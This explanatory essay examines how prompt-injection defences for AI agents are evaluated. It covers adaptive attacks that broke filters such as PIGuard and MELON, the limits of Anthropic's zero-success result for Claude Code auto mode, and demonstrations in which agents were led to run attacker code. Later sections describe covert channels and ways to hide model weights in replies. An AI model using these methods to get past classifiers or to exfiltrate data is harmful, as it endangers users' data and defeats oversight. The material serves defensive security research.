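The table shows results for assistants running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo. The number of queries is the median needed for a first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
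| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Some of these defences did little even against the fixed attack, but PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely. A developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to doubt either of them.

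MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search reached 96%. The other defences did no better on their own benchmarks. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones. But the attacking model evaded it every time and made the protected model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

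The title of MELON's paper calls it a "provable defense". MELON relies on an injected instruction causing the same action in both runs. Without being told how MELON worked, the search found text that caused the action only in the real run, and it succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, it wrote instructions that depended on which task the assistant was doing, and the rate rose to 95%. Whatever was proved about MELON did not cover such conditional instructions.

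GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search broke it in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who put a filter in front of the model and ran only the fixed attack could have reported an attack success rate of zero, even if the filter did nothing.

People did even better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both faced, at least one competitor succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search.

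### The four filters

The filters in these tests looked for injected instructions in text the assistant was about to read, not in what it wrote or sent. The results carry over best to output filters that use a trained model to flag suspicious messages, since an attacker can search for wording that the model misclassifies.

The search had an advantage over most real attackers because it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. It succeeded against PromptGuard, Protect AI and Model Armor in at least 90% of scenarios. It succeeded least often against PIGuard, but an assistant using PIGuard completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. The researchers doubt that PIGuard would still outperform the other filters if it were adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

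Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notices, so a filter that blocked them would also have to block many real notices. The attacks still got through when the team combined several filters. Protect AI's filter stopped some data theft, but only because it misclassified the secret as an attack and removed it before the assistant could read it, so the team excluded those tasks from its results.

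Another group had already broken the same Protect AI filter. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their assumed attacker had full access to the models and defences, and could use gradients to find a string of characters to add to each injected instruction. On Vicuna, the filter caught 61% of the original attacks and 1% of those written to evade it.

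Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. Without a defence, the original attacks had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama, so the adaptive attacks on a defended Llama did far better than the original attacks on an undefended one. This is stronger evidence that the adaptive attacks were powerful than that the defences were weak, and the defences may still have made attacks harder.

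Zhan and colleagues also reported data theft separately. It takes two steps, because the assistant has to look up the private data and then send it. On Llama, its average success rate across the defences rose from 2% to 57%, compared with a rise from 5% to 87% for attacks that needed only one harmful action. The researchers attribute the difference to their method, which optimised the added string only for the assistant's first action, so a better attack might close the gap.

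### Why old attacks give a flattering score

Suppose s(x) is 1 if an attack with the text x succeeds and 0 if it fails. A test on n known attacks measures their average,

(s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n.

An attacker needs only one text that works, so he cares about the maximum of s(x) over everything he could write, which can be 1 even when the average is 0. Testing on more old attacks gives a better estimate of how the defence handles old attacks, but the tests may never include a text that works. Old attacks are also unusually easy to stop, because developers study them, and often train on them, when they build the defence.

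Earlier research found the same gap between average and worst-case performance. Carlini and colleagues noted that an attacker's small changes to inputs can often reduce a system to random guessing, even when it is more accurate than people on ordinary inputs.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that has a previous user's password in its context, and had language models attack other language models. Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see every earlier reply, but the defender remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Three attacking models, three defending models and five repetitions gave 945 contests. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

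| Attempts counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The ICML 2026 abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. Either way, a test that stopped after one attempt would have made these models look almost perfectly safe. The rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

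An attacker with fifteen attempts could do better than one with a single attempt just by having more chances, even if it learned nothing. To check this, the researchers gave another attacker 15 attempts on three scenarios but hid its earlier attempts and the replies from it. This attacker won none of 36 contests, while the attacker with a memory won 13, so all of the success in this small test came from adapting.

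They also replayed recorded attacks, as a fixed test set does. Sequences that had succeeded against one model succeeded against it again in 67% of trials, but against a different model in only 12%. A developer who tests a new model on attacks collected from older ones can therefore expect a low attack success rate, whether or not the new model is safer.

The percentages in the table do not estimate how often real products would fail. The researchers revised the scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, so some gap between the first and fifteenth attempts was likely. The defenders also had no tools and could only write answers. In a separate experiment that let the defender remember earlier attempts, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%.

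### One filter, tested at 0% and 83%

Designers can run adaptive tests on their own defences, and one group published two such tests with very different results. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to delete injected instructions from incoming text. Across three benchmarks, the model cut the average success rate of standard attacks from over 40% to about 2%, with little effect on ordinary work.

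The researchers then wrote attacks by hand, addressed to the filter itself, to persuade it to leave the injected instruction in place. None succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 1% did on another benchmark. They also reported results, supplied by Chawin Sitawarin of Nasr's team, for the automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which succeeded 83% of the time on AgentDojo. The filter still performed best of the defences compared. The search succeeded 93% of the time against the next best and 100% of the time with no defence.

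Both tests were adaptive because the attacker knew about the filter and designed attacks for it. But the hand-written attack was weak, as the paper's own results suggest. Against an assistant with no filter, it succeeded only 15.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the standard attack it was based on. The changes the researchers made to get past the filter had made the attack less effective against the assistant.

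Wang and colleagues say in their limitations section that the stronger attack breaks their defence, although their abstract still describes attack success rates as near zero. They call an attacker with full knowledge of the system unrealistic but useful as a worst case. Their evidence supports the claim that DataFilter stops common attacks and slightly reduces the success of one strong search-based attack. If they had published only the results for hand-written attacks, readers would have seen an almost perfect score on an adaptive test.

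### When an attack fails

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker is weak, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of 315 as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won only 17 against the same defenders. Together, the three attacking models found about twice as many distinct working attacks as the best one found alone, with three times the effort. Some models also refuse to write certain attacks, so a test that relies on them will miss those attacks.

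The result also depends on what the attacker can see. Zhan's attackers had the models' weights and Nasr's had the filters' confidence scores, while someone who tries to steal data by emailing a stranger's assistant may see nothing unless the attack works. Even if a well-equipped attacker never succeeds, a statistical bound based on that result covers only attacks produced in the same way.

The definition of success can change the numbers as much as the attack does. Under Jain and colleagues' main rule, 108 of 945 contests counted as successes. A broader rule, which searched the whole output for forbidden text, gave 152, and a narrower one, which excluded some doubtful approvals of computer code, gave 97. Some of the extra successes under the broader rule were replies that repeated a secret the attacker had already supplied. However, the main rule could miss a real leak inside a refusal.

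*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such problems are inherent to the field. Researchers attacking image classifiers had a clear goal, which was to make the classifier give a wrong label, and a clear limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. They could use gradients to search efficiently within that limit. Attacks on language models have no comparable limit because any text is allowed, and people often find better attacks than optimisation does. If a defence is meant to stop "harmful" output, testers also need a person or an automated system to judge what is harmful.

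Tests of defences often use another language model as the judge, which can make them circular. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence rejects whatever the judge would call unsafe, the judge will by definition rate the defence perfectly safe. Deep and colleagues' test had the same problem because its filter and scorer missed the same cases, though both used exact matching rather than a model.

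Data exfiltration avoids part of this problem. In a longer version of their paper, titled *Position*, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, and that a tester can check directly whether an assistant sent an email. A tester can also apply Dongol's definition of a leak without judging harm. But the attacker may still write anything, and the assistant may take many steps that the attacker can't see. Companies also change these assistants without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

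For research meant to advance understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend smaller problems with exact definitions. They report an objection that the old limits on pixel changes were always artificial and that researchers are now working on problems people actually have. The objection is reasonable and explains why good tests are difficult, but it doesn't make the existing tests more reliable.

### Does it help to make attacks expensive?

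The defenders' best reply is that an imperfect defence will still stop most attackers if breaking it takes skill and money. Nasr's team partly agrees, and recommends filters as a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar view, that lowering the probability of failure may be enough. They accept that layers of defence have protected users, but warn that secrecy and complexity also prevent outsiders from checking how much protection there is. They add that defences can improve against typical attacks while barely improving against the worst ones.

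The query counts in *The Attacker Moves Second* give a rough estimate of what an attack costs. Wang and colleagues calculate that running one AgentDojo task on GPT-4o costs about 4.3 cents. At that price, the median 13 queries against an undefended assistant cost 56 cents, the 46 queries against PIGuard about 2 dollars, and all 800 queries about 34 dollars. These sums leave out the model that writes the attacks, which could easily cost more, but they are small compared with the value of a company's email.

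An attacker may also need to pay only once to find an attack. If finding it costs D and it works on N people, the cost per victim is D/N, so a 34-dollar attack that works on a thousand users costs about 3 cents per user. The replay results suggest that reusing an attack is realistic when the victims all use the same model, but much less realistic when they use different models.

The reply is stronger when the attacker cannot practise. Anyone can buy a subscription to a popular assistant and test attacks on their own account. But if a bank builds an assistant that outsiders can't use, each query might be another strange email to a bank employee, and 46 of them could attract attention. In 29% of scenarios, PIGuard also resisted the attacker's full 800 queries.

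Whether a defence really is expensive to break is therefore a factual question, and readers can check the answer only if the report of the test includes:

- what the attacker knew about the defence, and what he could see after each attempt;
- who or what carried out the attacks, and how much time, money and computing they used;
- the success rate after each number of attempts, since a single figure hides whether it was still rising;
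- the success rate of the same attack with the defence removed, which would expose an attack as weak as DataFilter's hand-written one;
- exactly what counted as a success, and whether the rate is per attempt or per target;
- how often a successful attack worked again, on the same system and on others;
- how much ordinary work the assistant could still do.

A broken defence can look excellent when attackers' success is measured per attempt rather than per target. In the human competition, only 0.4% of the attacks submitted against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, even though participants beat every challenge. Rates per attempt also depend on who is attacking. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it, probably because the submissions came from different people, with different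 skill and effort.

With these details, a designer can replace "our defence is robust" with a claim that someone can refute. For example, the claim might be that an attacker who sees only the assistant's replies needs more than 500 attempts to succeed against half of a stated set of targets. An attacker who does so in 100 attempts has disproved it. The claim also needs a date, because how hard an attack is depends on the tools available, and attackers can now use better models than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that wrote the attacks in Nasr's search.

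## Claude Code's auto mode: no successful attack in 720 attempts

Defenders can use better models too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside company made 720 prompt injection attempts against agents in auto mode, and none succeeded. Within three weeks of that announcement, two independent researchers had each got the agent to run an attacker's code in more than half of their trials.

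### What the second model checks

Claude Code runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Some programmers switched the requests off, and Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for them.

Auto mode has two layers. A probe scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. A classifier, which is also a Claude model, then judges each action before it runs. The classifier is therefore an output filter that tries to judge what an action would do instead of matching fixed text.

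The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot get an action approved by arguing for it, and withholds what the agent has read so that injected instructions cannot reach the classifier. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to post a project's passwords to a web address, the classifier can still block the post without seeing the file, because the user did not ask for it. OpenAI's checker for Codex also reads shortened tool outputs, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

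This design relies heavily on the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every action tested when the user's message contained the instruction for it. A programmer who pastes untrusted text into a message may therefore give the text's author the same authority as the programmer.

Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing those in the project folder. For the rest, the classifier applies more than twenty default rules, including bans on sending internal data outside and running code from external repositories. Since the summer, users have been unable to approve data exfiltration in auto mode and must leave the mode or run the command themselves.

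Anthropic's threat model lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: eagerness to help, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a goal of its own. It does not specify what an attacker controls or knows, or exactly which outcomes count as a breach. In Anthropic's test on 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration, the classifier missed 5.7% of them.

### Better than an average user

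Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended this to every plan. Anthropic said it had tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. Its main argument was that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure.

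The strongest evidence for this came from a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to calculate how often both, only one, or neither stopped the command.

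| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The gap is still large enough to support Anthropic's comparison for plainly dangerous commands. But an attacker will try to make the agent's commands look ordinary, and the study does not show how well people or auto mode would handle such commands.

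Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against more deliberate attacks by inserting them into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### What the 720 attempts were

Anthropic commissioned the prompt injection test from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have led to an irreversible, harmful action, such as data exfiltration, financial fraud or credential phishing. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand, so it could not have trained its models on them.

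In its announcement, Anthropic reports 720 failed attempts on the three Claude models tested in auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), but does not make clear whether each model faced 720 attempts or all three shared them. The other results suggest 720 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had attack success rates of 5.83% and 19.03% in its two settings, which match 42 and 137 successes out of 720. An even split among three models would give 240 attempts each, and no whole number out of 240 gives 19.03%.

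| System | Setting | Attack success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

With auto mode off (the second row), only about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, and a difference of two could easily be chance. The test is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks on their own, but very weak evidence that the classifier works. Apollo's 7% figure is more informative about the classifier.

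The comparison with Codex also has limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test excluded the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results.

The attacks' designers had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them unchanged against the systems in the table. Attacks carried over poorly between models in Jain and colleagues' replays, so a low success rate was likely even without auto mode. Anthropic had earlier run a harder test on its browser agent, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and reported a success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards. Nicholas Carlini, whose 2019 guidance treats attacks unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, contributed to the August announcement.

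### What zero successes prove

No successes in a test does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, the bound is about 0.42%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

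1 − (1 − 0.0042)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The true rate could also be far lower. If it were one in a million, the same attacker would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding. A test of 720 attempts would most likely produce no successes at that rate, but it would also produce none 5% of the time at the higher rate, so the result can't rule out either.

The upper bound of 0.42% treats the ten runs of each scenario as independent. They probably aren't, because a model that detects a trick once tends to detect it again. If all ten runs always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 separate trials, and the upper bound would be about 4.1%.

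The truth is probably somewhere in between. A rough rule from survey statistics divides the 720 attempts by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts and the bound is 2.3%. A statistician would normally estimate ρ by checking whether the successes cluster in a few scenarios, but that isn't possible here because there were no successes.

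Results for an earlier model suggest that the correlation matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Attacks on some targets evidently kept failing, so an attacker's chances grow more slowly than the simple formula predicts. The 98% above is therefore too high for someone who keeps repeating one attack, though it may be too low for someone who learns from each failure.

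The bound is weaker still for data exfiltration alone, because the 72 scenarios also covered fraud and phishing. Anthropic does not say how many scenarios covered each kind of attack. If 24 covered data exfiltration, and each scenario counted as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate for exfiltration attacks would be about 12%.

All of these bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Suppose a fraction q of the attacks that users face are of some other kind, which succeeds at rate r. The overall success rate is then

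(1 − q)p + qr.

The test puts a bound on p but provides no information about r. An attacker who finds a kind of attack that works can use only that kind, which makes q equal to 1 and p irrelevant. More runs of the same 72 scenarios would tighten the bound on p but still provide no information about r.

Changing the setting can make a large difference even for a single model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 out of 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer through its screen, attackers had broken through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. The classifier's results also vary with who writes the test. It missed 17% of 52 overeager actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. On outside researchers' scenarios, which included routine jobs such as clearing out old files, it missed 81% of the actions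 that exceeded the user's request, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

### Attacks from outside the test

The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. He also described an attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. The agent follows a project's instructions to download some files with a helper program before running the tests, but the helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Programmers routinely install helper programs, so the command looks normal, and the theft happens inside a program that the classifier does not monitor.

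A few days later, veganmosfet's blog post *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026) described an attack that began with a picture containing a hidden puzzle. The agent was only supposed to describe the project, but it followed the clues to an unknown server, downloaded a program and ran it. The classifier allowed this in 6 of 10 trials.

The blogger veganmosfet recorded the classifier's ratings, and actions rated above 50 were blocked. In one blocked trial, the classifier rated the action 78, with the correct explanation that the agent's improvised safety wrapper would not confine untrusted code. In one of the successful trials, the agent had put several steps into a single script it wrote, and the classifier gave the command that ran the script a 15. Despite the successful trials, veganmosfet called Opus 5 with auto mode the hardest prompt injection challenge they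 had seen.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), challenged Anthropic's figure of zero successful attacks. He asked Claude Code to summarise a web page that led to an archive of encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder, but ran that decoder in the attacker's folder, where Python loaded a hostile file in place of one of its standard components. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that two versions of the attack succeeded three times out of five, and a third succeeded four times out of five.

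Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and Rehberger did not present the results as a general rate. But they are enough to show that the attack does not resemble those in the Trajectory Labs test. At a success rate of 4.1%, an attack would succeed at least three times in a set of five runs only about once in 1,500 sets.

Rehberger's demonstration opened the computer's calculator instead of stealing anything. But the hostile program also contacted his server, and a real attacker could have used the same connection to send out the programmer's files. Auto mode checks the commands that Claude issues, so once a command has started a hostile program, auto mode doesn't check the connections that program makes. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so.

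### Did the attacks refute the claim?

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and not a security guarantee. Crosley reports that Anthropic also said the classifier is not expected to catch a chain of steps that each look harmless, but The Next Web presents this point as Rehberger's own interpretation.

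The attacks don't contradict the test result, which covers only what happened in 720 attempts. They also do little to weaken the comparison with an average user. Anthropic says people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, and few users would have noticed that a decoder was about to run in the wrong folder.

But Anthropic staff had made much broader claims. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said before the announcement that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Afterwards, Thariq Shihipar suggested that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's three conditions for data theft. Boris Cherny wrote that layers of defence could reduce the success rate of unseen injections to approximately zero. Taken at face value, the first two claims are false. Whether Cherny's is true depends on which unseen attacks he meant.

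One could defend the auto mode result by arguing that Rehberger's attack was not a prompt injection. Willison (2026) accepted this point from a reader, since Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and he renamed the method a "confused environment attack". The reader is right under the strict definition of prompt injection, so Rehberger's result is compatible with a claim about prompt injection alone. But a programmer who loses her passwords is harmed either way. The argument is also weaker for veganmosfet's attack, in which the server's error messages suggested what the agent should do next.

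Judging by Anthropic's own design post, both attacks seem to fall within auto mode's scope, so a reader could reasonably have expected it to stop them. According to the post, the defence applies whatever caused the dangerous action. Anthropic tells the classifier to judge an action's real effect, even if the agent has hidden a dangerous command inside a harmless-looking script, and lists running code from external repositories among the things to block. The post doesn't exempt chains of innocent steps.

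Anthropic had also published warnings. It gave the classifier's miss rates in the design post, and in the August announcement it said that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended human review for important changes to live systems. Its reply to Rehberger is consistent with those warnings. But the company advertised an attack success rate of zero without stating which attacks the figure covered, and the limit that excluded Rehberger's attack became public only after he had carried it out. Carlini and colleagues' principle is that an attack outside the threat model does not break a defence, but a designer can rely on it only if the threat model was stated before the attack.

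Anthropic could have stated in advance, in one sentence, which attacks its defence should stop. It could have claimed that an attacker who controls one website and can practise on his own copy of Claude Code cannot make a user's copy run his program. Or it could have claimed only that Claude will not obey instructions it finds on a website. Rehberger's attack would have refuted the first claim but not the second. The second is less impressive, but users could have decided whether it was enough for them.

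### Turning test results into an estimate of cost

Even without a formal threat model, a developer can make better use of attack tests by including them in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) gives one that covers people who might use an AI assistant to cause harm.

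The developer first estimates how much harm would occur if nobody had the assistant. It then hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and measures how long the team takes, which shows how much the safeguards would delay a malicious user. The developer uses this delay, along with an estimate of how much effort such users are willing to make, to work out how much harm would occur with the assistant available. The difference between the two amounts of harm is the risk that the assistant adds.

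As an invented example, suppose 60 people would spend ten hours trying to misuse an assistant, but only 10 of them would spend a hundred. Safeguards that raise the time needed from ten hours to a hundred would deter 50 of the 60. The argument doesn't require the safeguards to be unbreakable, and critics can dispute each number separately.

This method needs the time it takes to develop a successful attack, which neither Trajectory Labs' test nor Rehberger's attack provides. Trajectory Labs ran finished attacks a fixed number of times, and Rehberger reported how often his attack worked. A better test would pay skilled attackers to work against the current version of auto mode and record the hours until their first success.

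The reasoning about zero successes can also be applied to hours instead of attempts. Suppose a team spent 500 hours without success and had the same chance of succeeding in every hour. The 95% upper bound on that chance would be about 0.6% per hour, so a successful attack would take at least 167 hours on average. That figure would apply only to attackers with similar skills and tools. Rehberger had ChatGPT disguise his hostile file, and better models could shorten the work further.

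For data exfiltration, the developer would have to change other parts of the argument. Someone who misuses an assistant is its user, while a data thief attacks other people's assistants and can spread the cost of finding one attack over many victims. At $150 an hour, 167 hours cost about $25,000, or $2.50 per victim if the attack works on 10,000 programmers. The developer therefore has to estimate how many people an attack could reach before anyone noticed and blocked it.

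The baseline for comparison would also change. Programmers who don't use auto mode may approve each action themselves, switch off the checks or work without an agent. Auto mode compares well with the first two but not necessarily with the third. The testers would also have to count a breach whenever private data reached the attacker, including through programs the agent had started, because a score based only on the agent's own commands would miss the route Willison described.

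The estimate also has to include how much an attacker gains from each success. A hostile program that runs with a programmer's full access can read everything on the computer that the programmer can. Rehberger advises people to run coding agents in an isolated environment that has restricted network access and doesn't contain their passwords and keys. An attacker who got past the classifier would then find less to steal and fewer ways to send it out.

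## Limiting how much data can leave, whatever its form

An isolated environment limits where an agent can send data. A developer can also limit how much data leaves in total, without judging its destination or content. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on text compression, describes the idea for a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

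Counting is enough to prove this. C bits can form at most 2^C different messages. Suppose the secret is one of 2^n equally likely values, and the thief makes one guess after reading the message. He can make at most 2^C different guesses, so his chance of being right is at most

2^C / 2^n = 2^(C − n).

If 10 bits leave and the secret is a 128-bit key, an attacker's chance of guessing it is at most 2^−118. Like any capacity bound, this does not depend on a list of attacks, but the capacity figure is right only if the developer has found every channel through which data can leave.

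### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run another person's program on private data without the program passing the data to that person. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

Some of the leaks he describes are hard to spot. The program's owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amount it charges. It can also send data by opening and closing a file while another program checks whether the file is in use, or by making the computer run faster or slower while the other program times the difference.

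Lampson's main remedy was to find every channel and let the customer decide what goes into it, for example by calculating the bill himself. Lampson thought the number of channels in an operating system was large but finite, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system. Blocking channels can take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, he also suggested limiting each channel's capacity instead. A restricted format for bills, for instance, might limit that channel to a few bits or tens of bits.

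### How fast a leak the Pentagon would accept

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned this alternative into guidance for computers that held files at several levels of secrecy. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (the Orange Book) classed any covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth. Many terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought a computer should not be called secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could output it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system also had to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

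The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explained to manufacturers how to apply these rules. They had to search the design for anything that one program could change and another could observe, then estimate how fast each of these channels could carry data without interference. They could then remove the channel, slow it down or monitor it.

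For example, the Secure Xenix operating system had a fixed-size table of files in use. A program with access to secrets could send a bit by filling the table or leaving a space, and a second program could read the bit by trying to open a file. Each bit took between 18 and 30 milliseconds. The guide calculates the capacity as the long-run value of log₂ N(t) / t, where N(t) is the number of different messages the first program could send in time t, and gets about 48 bits per second. A designer could reduce this capacity by delaying the "table full" error, which ordinary programs rarely encounter.

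According to the guide, the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy". They were based on what designers could achieve without slowing computers too much and on the speed of old terminals. Neither is a measure of how much harm a leak would do.

### Stealing a model through its own replies

Capacity limits suit very large secrets, such as an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which can take up a terabyte. But a company serving a popular model has to send out hundreds of gigabytes of replies a day, so a cap high enough to let those replies through could also let a thief take the whole model within days.

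*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the replies so that the company can lower the cap, since text compresses much better than weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, instead limit how much hidden data the replies can contain. Their threat model is formal, and it gives the attacker a great deal:

- He controls the server that runs the model and can alter every reply.
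- An accomplice outside can send any prompt and read the replies.
- He has no other way out, such as the timing of replies, a developer's laptop or a stolen disk.
- He cannot touch the server that checks replies or the log of prompts and replies, and he cannot predict which replies it will check.

The attack class is every way of hiding n random bits in replies that the checker accepts. It includes the method Ball and colleagues used, in which encrypted data replaces the random numbers that choose each word. Rinberg and colleagues take away that freedom by recording the seed, a starting number from which the software computes all its random numbers. A reply then goes through these steps:

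1. The log stores the prompt, the reply and the seed.
2. The checking server picks replies at random and runs each one through its own copy of the model. A single pass gives the probabilities of every possible token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at each position.
3. It recomputes the random numbers from the seed and estimates how likely an honest server was to choose each token in the reply.
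4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose.

With exact arithmetic, an honest server could produce only one reply to each prompt and seed. Real chips round their results and add numbers in varying orders, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were near-ties, and the attacker can choose either token at those positions without being noticed.

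If the checker would accept any token in a set Aₜ at position t, the reply can carry at most

log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … bits.

A reply of 500 tokens with ten two-way ties can therefore hide 10 bits. If the attacker could choose every token freely, at roughly 16 bits each, a reply of the same length could carry 8,000 bits.

### How solid is the 0.5% figure?

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models on 500 ordinary chat prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, replies that passed the check could carry less than 0.5% as much hidden data as unchecked replies, so stealing the same amount of data would take more than 200 times as long.

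The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The rate is per token, so the first figure allows up to five false alarms in every 500-token reply, while the second means one in every twenty such replies. A security team could tolerate the second much more easily.

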